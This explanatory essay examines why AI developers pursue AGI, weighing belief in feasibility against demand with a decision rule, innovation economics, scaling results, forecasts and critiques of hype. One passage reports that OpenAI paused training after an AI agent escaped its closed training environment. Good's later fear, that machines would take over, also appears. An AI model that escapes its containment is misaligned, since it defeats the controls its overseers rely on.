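# Why AI developers pursue artificial general intelligence: belief that it can be built, and demand for what it would do

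## The question, and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people do it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of that work. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have declared one or both as their goal. Some observers think the developers simply came to believe it could be done. Others point to diseases and scientific problems that people have failed to solve, the wages employers would save, the hope of workers who are easier to direct, or the fear that a rival will get there first. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so it helps to define early what would count as "the reason".

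### What the companies say they are building

The term "AGI" is older than the companies' interest in it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, many early researchers used it to mean the original ambition of AI, adding "general" to distinguish that ambition from programs built for one problem. The meaning has since narrowed, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from any task a person can do, including making coffee, to tasks done at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those.

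That last version comes from OpenAI, whose charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives the organization's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that even this leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people.

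For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the meaning of AGI. Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its investor and commercial partner, Microsoft would lose those rights once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to define that point. Documents that OpenAI gave investors set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed to let an independent expert panel judge whether AGI had arrived, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause.

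Less than five months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In response, Siegler (2026) called AGI a marketing term in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

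Some of the confusion comes from treating capability and generality as a single scale. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mostly about generality, thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks it has not arrived, because he expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than today's models need. Developers who want to build AGI may therefore be pursuing something that already exists or something nobody has come near building, depending on the definition. "Superintelligence" is also vague, but it does imply greater capability. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes systems "dramatically more capable than even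 AGI".

These developers state their aims in generous terms and don't mention profit, as one would expect of slogans. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has described "geniuses in a data center" making scientific leaps. Microsoft has a team working on "humanist superintelligence" to serve people, and Meta renamed its AI research arm to stress superintelligence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. The Chinese company DeepSeek also aims to build AGI.

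### Three things people call demand

People who say that developers are answering a demand for AGI may mean any of three things. A perceived need is the view that society has problems that only superhuman intelligence can solve, or that it can solve best. Paying demand is what customers will spend on AI, whether or not society needs it. Public support is whether people want the technology built, which they express through votes and polls rather than purchases.

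Need, paying demand and public support can easily differ. A cure for a disease that strikes only very poor people would meet an urgent need but have almost no paying customers. Software that drafts marketing emails has buyers, though few people would call it a need. A person can pay for a chatbot every month and still tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down.

Paying demand, need and public support also affect a developer in different ways. Paying demand shows up in the developer's accounts. A need affects the developer only if someone at the company cares about it, or if a government, insurer or charity pays to meet it. Public support acts more slowly, through laws, planning permission and the willingness of talented people to work for the developer.

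### A rule for deciding to build

A crude rule shows where each motive would enter. A developer builds when

**p × V > C**

Here p is the chance of success the developer believes in, V is what success would be worth to that developer, and C is the cost. V has three parts:

**V = profit + (a × benefit to others) + satisfaction of discovery**

The weight a is how much the developer cares about other people. At a = 0 the developer ignores benefits to them, and at a = 1 the developer values a dollar of benefit to a stranger as much as a dollar of profit.

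The economist Jacob Schmookler recognized discovery as a motive for invention. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he argued that new knowledge can stimulate invention by lowering its expected cost or by making a field more interesting to explore. An employer may fund an idea because it has become cheap to pursue, while the inventors work on it because they enjoy it. "The developer" in the rule likewise stands for several people. An investor, a chief executive and a researcher can back the same project but include different things in V.

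If C is $10 billion and V is $1 trillion, figures chosen only for illustration, the break-even value of p is C divided by V, or 1%. Developers who believe p is 0.1% expect a value of $1 billion, a tenth of the cost, and don't build, while those who believe it is 5% expect $50 billion and do. If V is only $100 billion, p must exceed 10%, so a developer who still believes it is 5% doesn't build.

| Expected value, with C at $10 billion | p = 0.1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
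|---|---|---|---|
| V = $1 trillion | $1 billion: no | $50 billion: build | $200 billion: build |
| V = $100 billion | $0.1 billion: no | $5 billion: no | $20 billion: build |

Belief and value multiply, so we can't say that belief supplied 60% of the decision and demand 40%, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length. Asking which one drives the decision can mean asking which changed before work started, or which one's removal would stop the work, and the answers may differ. Suppose p rises from 0.1% to 5% while V stays at $1 trillion, and work starts. The change in belief explains the timing. But if V then fell to $100 billion, the work would stop, just as it would if p fell back to 0.1%.

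The rule leaves out a good deal. Developers do not pay C all at once, and partial success brings in money. According to Willison's history, OpenAI planned in 2019 to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft to help cover its computing costs. A developer in that position can reasonably start with less than the break-even belief, since the first stage is cheap and its results will show whether to pay for the next. Spending more on computing raises both p and C. Defining AGI by an easier test also raises p, but passing that test is presumably worth less. Rivals matter too, because a developer that has them can lose by staying out.

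Harm is a more awkward omission. The benefit to others can be negative, and a developer whose a is above zero ought to count that. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders acknowledged that superintelligence might pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, but gave two reasons for building it anyway. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought stopping its creation would be risky and difficult. Only the first reason fits V as written.

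### Technology push and demand pull

Economists spent decades on a more general form of this question. The "technology push" view is that advances in science and engineering make inventions possible, and products follow. The "demand pull" view is that people invent things because there is a market for them. Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) is the classic argument for demand pull.

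Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, sets out the two premises behind the demand-pull view: the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit, and a larger market attracts more invention. Schmookler had counted patents on equipment for up to 23 industries and compared the counts with each industry's investment. Investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents between industries. When he instead grouped patents by the industry that produced the invention and compared them with sales, the figure fell to about 43%. He attributed the drop to technical opportunity, since firms in fields such as chemistry and electronics had richer knowledge to draw on.

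Scherer repeated the analysis with patents from 443 large American corporations, across 245 manufacturing industries. Investment now accounted for 54% of the variation in equipment patents, and purchases of materials for only 15% of the variation in patents on materials. Both links were statistically significant, so the results still supported demand-pull, but much more weakly than before.

By then, *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) had done more damage to the idea. Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed the studies that claimed to show demand governing innovation and found many of the conclusions invalid. Most of these studies used "demand" so broadly that it included influences belonging elsewhere. According to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), Mowery and Rosenberg objected that researchers had confused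 limitless human wants with market demand, and asked for a demonstrable shift in the demand curve, meaning that customers would now buy more at a given price. Anyone who cites the need for a cancer cure as "demand for AGI" is making the same mistake. Mowery and Rosenberg considered both demand and supply crucial, and criticized the exclusive preoccupation with one of them.

Chidamber and Kon compared eight of the main contributions and found that the answer depended largely on how the researchers had framed the question. Studies of individual firms and projects tended to find demand pull. A study that followed high-fructose corn syrup through forty years of records traced it to medical research on cell metabolism that was not aimed at making sweeteners. Members of a British team whose work is often cited in favour of pull disagreed about where an innovation had originated, even though they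 all had the same facts.

Schmookler's first premise is especially hard to apply to AGI. He could assume that if a railway wanted better equipment, somebody was able to invent it. For most of the history of AI, nobody could build general intelligence at any price. Mainstream researchers drifted away from the goal in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because, as Wang notes, they recognised how hard it was. People had probably not stopped wanting what such a machine could do. This is a reason to look for a change in p before looking for one in V, though it does not establish that p changed.

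### How to tell a motive from a claim

Outsiders cannot observe p or V, so they have to infer them from what developers say and do, and developers have reasons to present themselves well. Public statements are the weakest evidence. Legal filings and private papers are stronger, and actions that require developers to give something up are the strongest.

Public statements are weak evidence of what AI developers believe. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies have made imminent AGI central to their sales pitch for investment. The companies may still be sincere, but a founder who privately sees a 5% chance of AGI has the same incentive to sound certain as one who sees a 0.1% chance, so a listener learns very little from the certainty. Surveys of AGI projects' stated goals have the same weakness. Promises are only slightly better evidence. OpenAI's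 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. Keeping that promise could be extremely expensive, but OpenAI gave up little by making it and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

Before selling shares to the public, a company files a Form S-1 with the US securities regulator, and it is liable for misstatements in it. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This is a striking warning to give potential investors, but companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about.

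What a filing emphasizes can also mislead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Legal liability deters false statements of fact much more than it deters misleading accounts of motive. The mere mention of AGI is also weak evidence, since a company can mention it without trying to build it. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports that the Motley Fool, an investment publisher, counted 29 companies that had used AGI language in US filings since 2023.

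Emails, diaries and internal memos can be franker about reasons than public statements, because they weren't written for the public. But their writers were often trying to win over a colleague or investor, and when such papers surface in a lawsuit, one side has usually picked the passages. Even an authentic document is easy to read too much into. For example, the $100 billion profit test for AGI came from papers meant for investors. It may have been chosen because two companies dividing up rights need a threshold that an accountant can check, and an accountant can't check whether AGI "benefits all of humanity". The test therefore doesn't necessarily show that profit mattered more than the charter's stated concern for humanity.

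The best evidence of a developer's motive is conduct that puts it at a disadvantage, because a developer without that motive would probably have acted differently. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped the closed environment in which it was training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". If the pause did set OpenAI back, it should count for more than the declaration Altman and Brockman published at the end of November, that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But the only source for that setback is OpenAI itself, and a company might also pause to keep regulators or customers calm.

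Spending has the same ambiguity. Altman attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, made while its revenue was relatively small, to a belief in universal prosperity. Someone who expected only profit would have bought the same computers. A purchase on that scale suggests that whoever approved it thought p × V was larger than C, but it doesn't show what V consisted of. Decisions are more informative when the motives would lead to different choices, as when a developer withholds a profitable product because it would hurt people, or keeps funding a useful one at a loss.

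## Belief that AGI can be built

Much of today's developers' confidence that they can build AGI came from seeing neural networks of roughly the same design keep improving as people trained them with more computing power.

### From a result to a bigger budget

A neural network is a program containing many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the program's answers match a set of examples. For a language model, the examples are huge amounts of text, and the task is to guess what comes next. Scaling means building a bigger network and training it on more examples with more computers, while keeping the method mostly the same.

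For decades the hardware was too weak for neural networks to work well. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) dates the change to about 2010, when large collections of data and cheap video-game processors brought dramatic improvements without any profound theoretical breakthrough. On a standard test of recognizing photographs, Google's network had an error rate of 4.8%, against about 5% for people. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that getting a computer to describe an image would take at least twenty more years of basic research, but a month later Google announced a network that wrote captions for images.

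DeepMind's founders had committed to these methods early. In 2013 they published a test in which their system played seven Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat every previous algorithm at six of them and was superhuman at three. Within weeks Google bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars.

OpenAI put the pattern into a formula. In a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one guessed the next word. The error fell along a smooth curve, roughly:

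**error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05**

Ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing. A developer could therefore predict how much its next purchase of computing would reduce the error, and could also see that it would need a great deal of money. But the formula covers only the guessing of words. Nobody can tell from it what error rate would amount to AGI, or whether any would, so people who treat it as a route to AGI are adding a belief of their own. Even a critic of the whole enterprise, Belsunces Gonçalves, counts the paper that presented the formula and ChatGPT's later success among the things that made the belief persuasive (*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

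Belief and funding form a loop. When a result suggests that more computing will give more ability, people who see it raise their estimate of p. The higher estimate persuades investors or a parent company to pay for more computing, and the next model confirms the belief or weakens it.

OpenAI's founders started before they had evidence of this kind. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, writes that they began "because we believed that AGI was possible", when few people cared and most of those who did thought they had no chance. They did not know they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". In 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Metz (2023), in *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, describes a dinner a few days later at which Altman showed the contract, under which the money would help OpenAI build AGI. Altman had reorganized OpenAI as a "capped-profit" company,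 which could promise investors a return up to a limit, according to *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* (2023).

Investors could try ChatGPT for themselves after its release in November 2022. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership two months later. Belsunces Gonçalves recounts that SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, with AGI research as one of its stated purposes.

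A disappointing model should weaken the belief that AGI can be built, and for some observers GPT-5 came close to doing so in August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. Yet the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The results could therefore encourage someone who had expected the old trend to continue, even if they disappointed someone who had expected a leap.

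### What leaders said about feasibility

In a 2019 conversation with Metz, Altman compared OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. "Technology happens because it is possible," he said, paraphrasing the project's scientific leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer. The *New York Times* published the remark in March 2023, and Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research* (2023) quotes it from there.

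Taken literally, the sentence explains everything by p and leaves out V and C. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, come close to this when they list technical feasibility first among the reasons the industry continues, citing "Gabor's Law" that people end up building everything that is technologically possible. But supersonic passenger flight is possible, and airlines gave it up in 2003 because it didn't pay. The Manhattan Project itself is an awkward example, because physicists' discoveries made a bomb thinkable, but it took a world war to get a government to pay for one.

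Altman's best-known statement of confidence came on January 5, 2025, when he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out, and his wording leaves unclear which definition of AGI he meant. VentureBeat explained the claim with an OpenAI definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while Time used OpenAI's older definition, about economically valuable work. Still, knowing how to build AGI implies that the remaining obstacles are mostly money and engineering, so the statement expresses one of the strongest forms of the belief that AGI can be built.

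Two weeks later, some enthusiasts had taken hints from OpenAI employees as a sign that the company already had AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told them to cut their expectations "100x".

Other leaders have been more willing to name dates, and Belsunces Gonçalves collects several. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, which would be late 2032 if he meant three thousand. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. Legg's estimate is the most interesting because it predates the Atari results and the huge investments, although he was already helping to run a company with AGI as its product.

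### Curiosity without confidence

Geoffrey Hinton did more than almost anyone to make neural networks work. At a Royal Society conference in 2015, when Hinton worked at Google, Khatchadourian overheard him tell the philosopher Nick Bostrom that human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070". Hinton also expected political systems to use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that there were the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

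The remark echoes Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists pursue what is "technically sweet" and argue about its uses after they have succeeded. It is also fairly good evidence of motive, because Hinton had a more flattering answer ready and gave one that made the work look worse.

It shows a flaw in the rule p × V > C, too. The rule counts satisfaction of discovery as part of V, as if researchers had to wait for AGI to enjoy it. Hinton would have been over 120 in 2070, so any chance of personally seeing AGI was close to zero. Satisfaction came from the discoveries along the way, and a better version of the rule adds those separately:

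**(p × V) + discovery along the way > C**

For a researcher on a salary, C is small, because someone else buys the computers. A low p then barely discourages the work.

Hinton has since described researchers in general this way. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said, "Researchers are interested in solving problems that have their curiosity," and gave examples such as getting a computer to recognize images or generate convincing videos. But for the companies' owners, he said, "what's driving the research is short-term profits". *Fortune* published the article in March 2026, but an earlier version ran in August 2025, so the remarks are at least that old.

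Hinton's claim about researchers describes people he has worked with for decades. His claim about owners is more of an inference, though he sold a company to Google and worked there for ten years. That claim is hard to reconcile with developers that have spent more than their revenue for years, unless "short-term profits" includes a rising share price.

Curiosity can't explain the scale of the effort either, because researchers can learn a great deal from small models, and many do. Someone has to want the large models enough to pay for them, and that person usually has to be more confident that AGI can be built than Hinton was in 2015.

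### What other researchers believed

In 2009 Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers working directly on AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarizes the answers. Eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students, and all but four were doing AI research. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In this test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and the organizers suggested imagining an hour-long conversation.

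Baum's team then asked respondents to suppose that AGI research received an extra $100 billion (or $1 billion in some cases, because of a typing error). This changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Most thought progress would come from designs combining several techniques, and they seem to have believed that the field lacked ideas more than money.

This is a tiny sample, and a conference on AGI attracts optimists. Yet in 2009 even people who thought AGI likely within their careers didn't think more funding would bring it much sooner. The scaling results gave developers reason to think otherwise. A person can believe for decades that AGI is possible and still have no reason to invest heavily in it, because p stays the same whatever C is. Once p seems to rise with C, the same person has a reason to raise money.

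Many researchers did not accept that reasoning. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the number who answered this question may be well below 475.

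Van der Weij reports in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose direct pursuit. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning programs that work with explicit rules and logic. These respondents may well think AGI is possible, but they doubted that developers could reach it by scaling up what they already had.

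AAAI's report gives another reason for academic caution. The field lost funding and respect during several "winters" after its leaders promised too much, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. For a time, many even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence".

Surveys that ask for dates show less movement than one might expect:

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Even odds by |
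|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, in AI Impacts | 21 conference attendees | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| Bostrom's poll, in Khatchadourian | AI researchers | Human-level AI | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | Nearly 3,000 researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |

The 2023 figure comes from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The questions and respondents differ, so small gaps between the dates mean little. But between the 2022 survey and the last one, in 2023, the expected wait for human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, according to AI Impacts' own summary, which *Expert Opinions* quotes. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys.

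### What the models did next

Greenblatt hoped the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, and it passed that mark within months of that date. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative, but warned that METR's estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

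In March 2025 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour. By November 2026 METR had added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the new results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On the original tasks, horizons had doubled about every four months.

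METR's time horizon trend is more certain than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR puts at 12 hours, might be anywhere from about 5 to 28.

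AI models have progressed less on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results and works best when a computer can check them.

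It is hard to judge whether the AAAI respondents were right to doubt that scaling "current approaches" would suffice. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning as well as the older training on text, and that could count as a new approach or as more of the same. Results since 2025 support the narrower belief on which the loop depends, that spending more on computing would keep making models more capable. They do not yet show that this spending also gives models good judgment about which research to do.

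METR's graph measures AI performance on software tasks, but it can also raise people's estimates of the probability that AGI, a much broader goal, can be built. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it everywhere, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. A Google DeepMind engineer called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

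### Confidence as a sales pitch

Critics suspect that developers manufacture much of this confidence to raise money. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the result "deep hype", meaning promises so large, and set so vaguely in the future, that nobody can check them now, while attention and investment keep flowing. On this account, changes in leaders' predicted dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles and competition. It should be possible to test this by checking whether predictions grow bolder before a company raises money and more cautious afterwards. But Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical and argues mainly by interpreting what leaders said.

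In March 2025 the news agency AFP found the same suspicion among academics. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who said businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thought even the companies' warnings of danger served this purpose, because they suggest that only the company giving the warning can be trusted to run the technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. Meta was itself spending heavily on AI, so LeCun's doubts suggest that an employer's interests don't determine what its scientists say.

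If the confidence were empty, the predictions should have failed. The record so far is mixed, and sceptics' predictions belong in it too:

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poggio, 2014: image captions need at least twenty years of research | Wrong within a month |
| Amodei, 2024: AGI as early as 2026, or much later | Depends on the definition; the wording allows almost any date |
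| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Agents arrived, mostly in software; their effect on output that year is hard to establish |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year | About 12 hours by early March; METR has since added longer tasks |
| Legg, 2011: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Still open |
| Hassabis, 2025: AGI begins to happen in 2030 | Still open |

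Altman's forecast was more accurate than someone who dismissed it as marketing would have expected. By the following January, the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours, and AI now writes most of the code at leading labs. But a prediction's accuracy doesn't prove whether the motive behind it was promotional. Altman may still have had such a motive, while Poggio, whose prediction was wrong, had nothing obvious to gain.

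Scaling further blurs the line between belief and promotion, because persuading investors can help make a prediction true. Suppose a founder privately believes that the chance of AGI is 1% with $1 billion and 10% with $100 billion. If the founder sounds confident enough to raise the larger sum, the chance increases tenfold by the founder's own estimate. The pitch would be exaggerated, but it would have contributed to any eventual success.

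Altman's public attempts to lower expectations are weak evidence against the hype reading, because a chief executive may also play down a rumour that the next product can't live up to. He told enthusiasts to calm down less than three months before the $40 billion round, and in 2023 had called short-term hype "totally out of control". Private papers are a little more informative. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison reproduces from the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, Altman favoured releasing a small model partly because doing so "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". He was plainly thinking about how OpenAI's actions looked to investors, but the email concerns rivals' funding and contains no hint that he privately doubted AGI.

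The best evidence against hype as a complete explanation is that confidence also grew among people with nothing to sell. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected human-level performance much sooner than those who answered in 2022. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list Hinton, who left Google in 2023, as expecting AGI between 2028 and 2030, about forty years sooner than he predicted in 2015, although they cite only "various statements". The think tank CFG makes a broader case in *Beyond the AI Hype*, pointing to technical progress, shorter expert timelines and sustained investment by traditionally conservative companies. The investment is the weakest evidence of the three, because hype may have attracted it.

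Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave AFP the simpler explanation that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies using them. The rule for deciding to build selects founders in the same way, since those who put p below the break-even level do something else. The people who end up running AGI companies will therefore be sincere and unusually confident. They will also tend to be overconfident, because anyone who overestimated p was more likely to start. Investors then select again by backing the founders who convince them. Selection probably explains more of the gap between companies and academics than deliberate deceit does, though companies may well also exaggerate.

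### Why the effort grew when it did

People wanted cures for disease and cheaper labour long before anyone trained a large neural network. If that demand stayed roughly constant, demand alone can't explain why spending on AGI was negligible in 2005 and enormous twenty years later. Growing belief that AGI could be built explains the timing better. Google bought DeepMind weeks after the Atari results, and much larger sums followed the scaling laws and ChatGPT.

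Researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2050 in Bostrom's poll and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, yet investment grew enormously between the two. The average researcher's forecast therefore can't explain that growth. The narrower belief that more computing power would bring progress probably drove it, and this belief mattered most among the few people able to spend billions.

Video-game processors made experiments cheaper, which lowered the cost of pursuing AGI (C). AI well short of AGI was also becoming profitable. In 2015 Bostrom noted that improving Amazon's book recommendations by even 1% was worth a lot of money. Such gains alone gave technology companies reason to fund AI research. ChatGPT then showed that enormous numbers of people would use a general chatbot. This raised estimates of both AGI's value (V) and the chance of building it (p), and nobody can cleanly separate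 the two effects after November 2022.

The timing argument also can't explain why the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI before the results that convinced others. Their reasons must lie in temperament, ambition or ideas they already held. The argument doesn't explain why developers want a general system when a collection of specialized ones might earn good money with less danger. And a motive such as profit can be essential to the pursuit of AGI even if it hasn't changed over time.

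## The claimed need for superhuman intelligence

I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, began his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

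Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's argument usually leave out its opening sentence and the condition about docility. Barrat thinks Good had in mind the dangers of the 1960s, such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race.

Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had been more specific about the benefits. Good expected machines to tackle the hardest problems of science, with medicine making "giant strides every month". They would also need to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with the overpopulation caused by curing disease and the unemployment caused by robots. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

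Good later changed his mind. He wrote in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### The argument today

Demis Hassabis has long described DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. In *Reflections*, Altman expects superintelligent tools to bring abundance and prosperity by speeding up scientific discovery. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a similar argument in much more detail.

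In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By then, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150.

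Amodei's January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI but focuses on the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay's warning that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and that human institutions may not be mature enough to wield it.

As an explanation of why companies build AGI, the argument needs four premises:

1. Important problems remain unsolved mainly because people aren't intelligent enough to solve them.
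2. Narrower AI couldn't solve them, or would do so much more slowly.
3. Solving them sooner is worth the extra risk that AGI brings.
4. Developers are building AGI for this reason.

The first three would justify building AGI, and the fourth is about developers' motives. A developer can sincerely act on a bad argument, or repeat a good one while acting for another reason.

### Where intelligence is in short supply

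Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. Amodei similarly asks how much, and how soon, greater intelligence would help with a task. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from another genius, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

Amodei lists five things that can limit even the cleverest researcher. Cells, animals and hardware can only work so fast. The data may not exist, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. Laws, habits and governments obstruct the work. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

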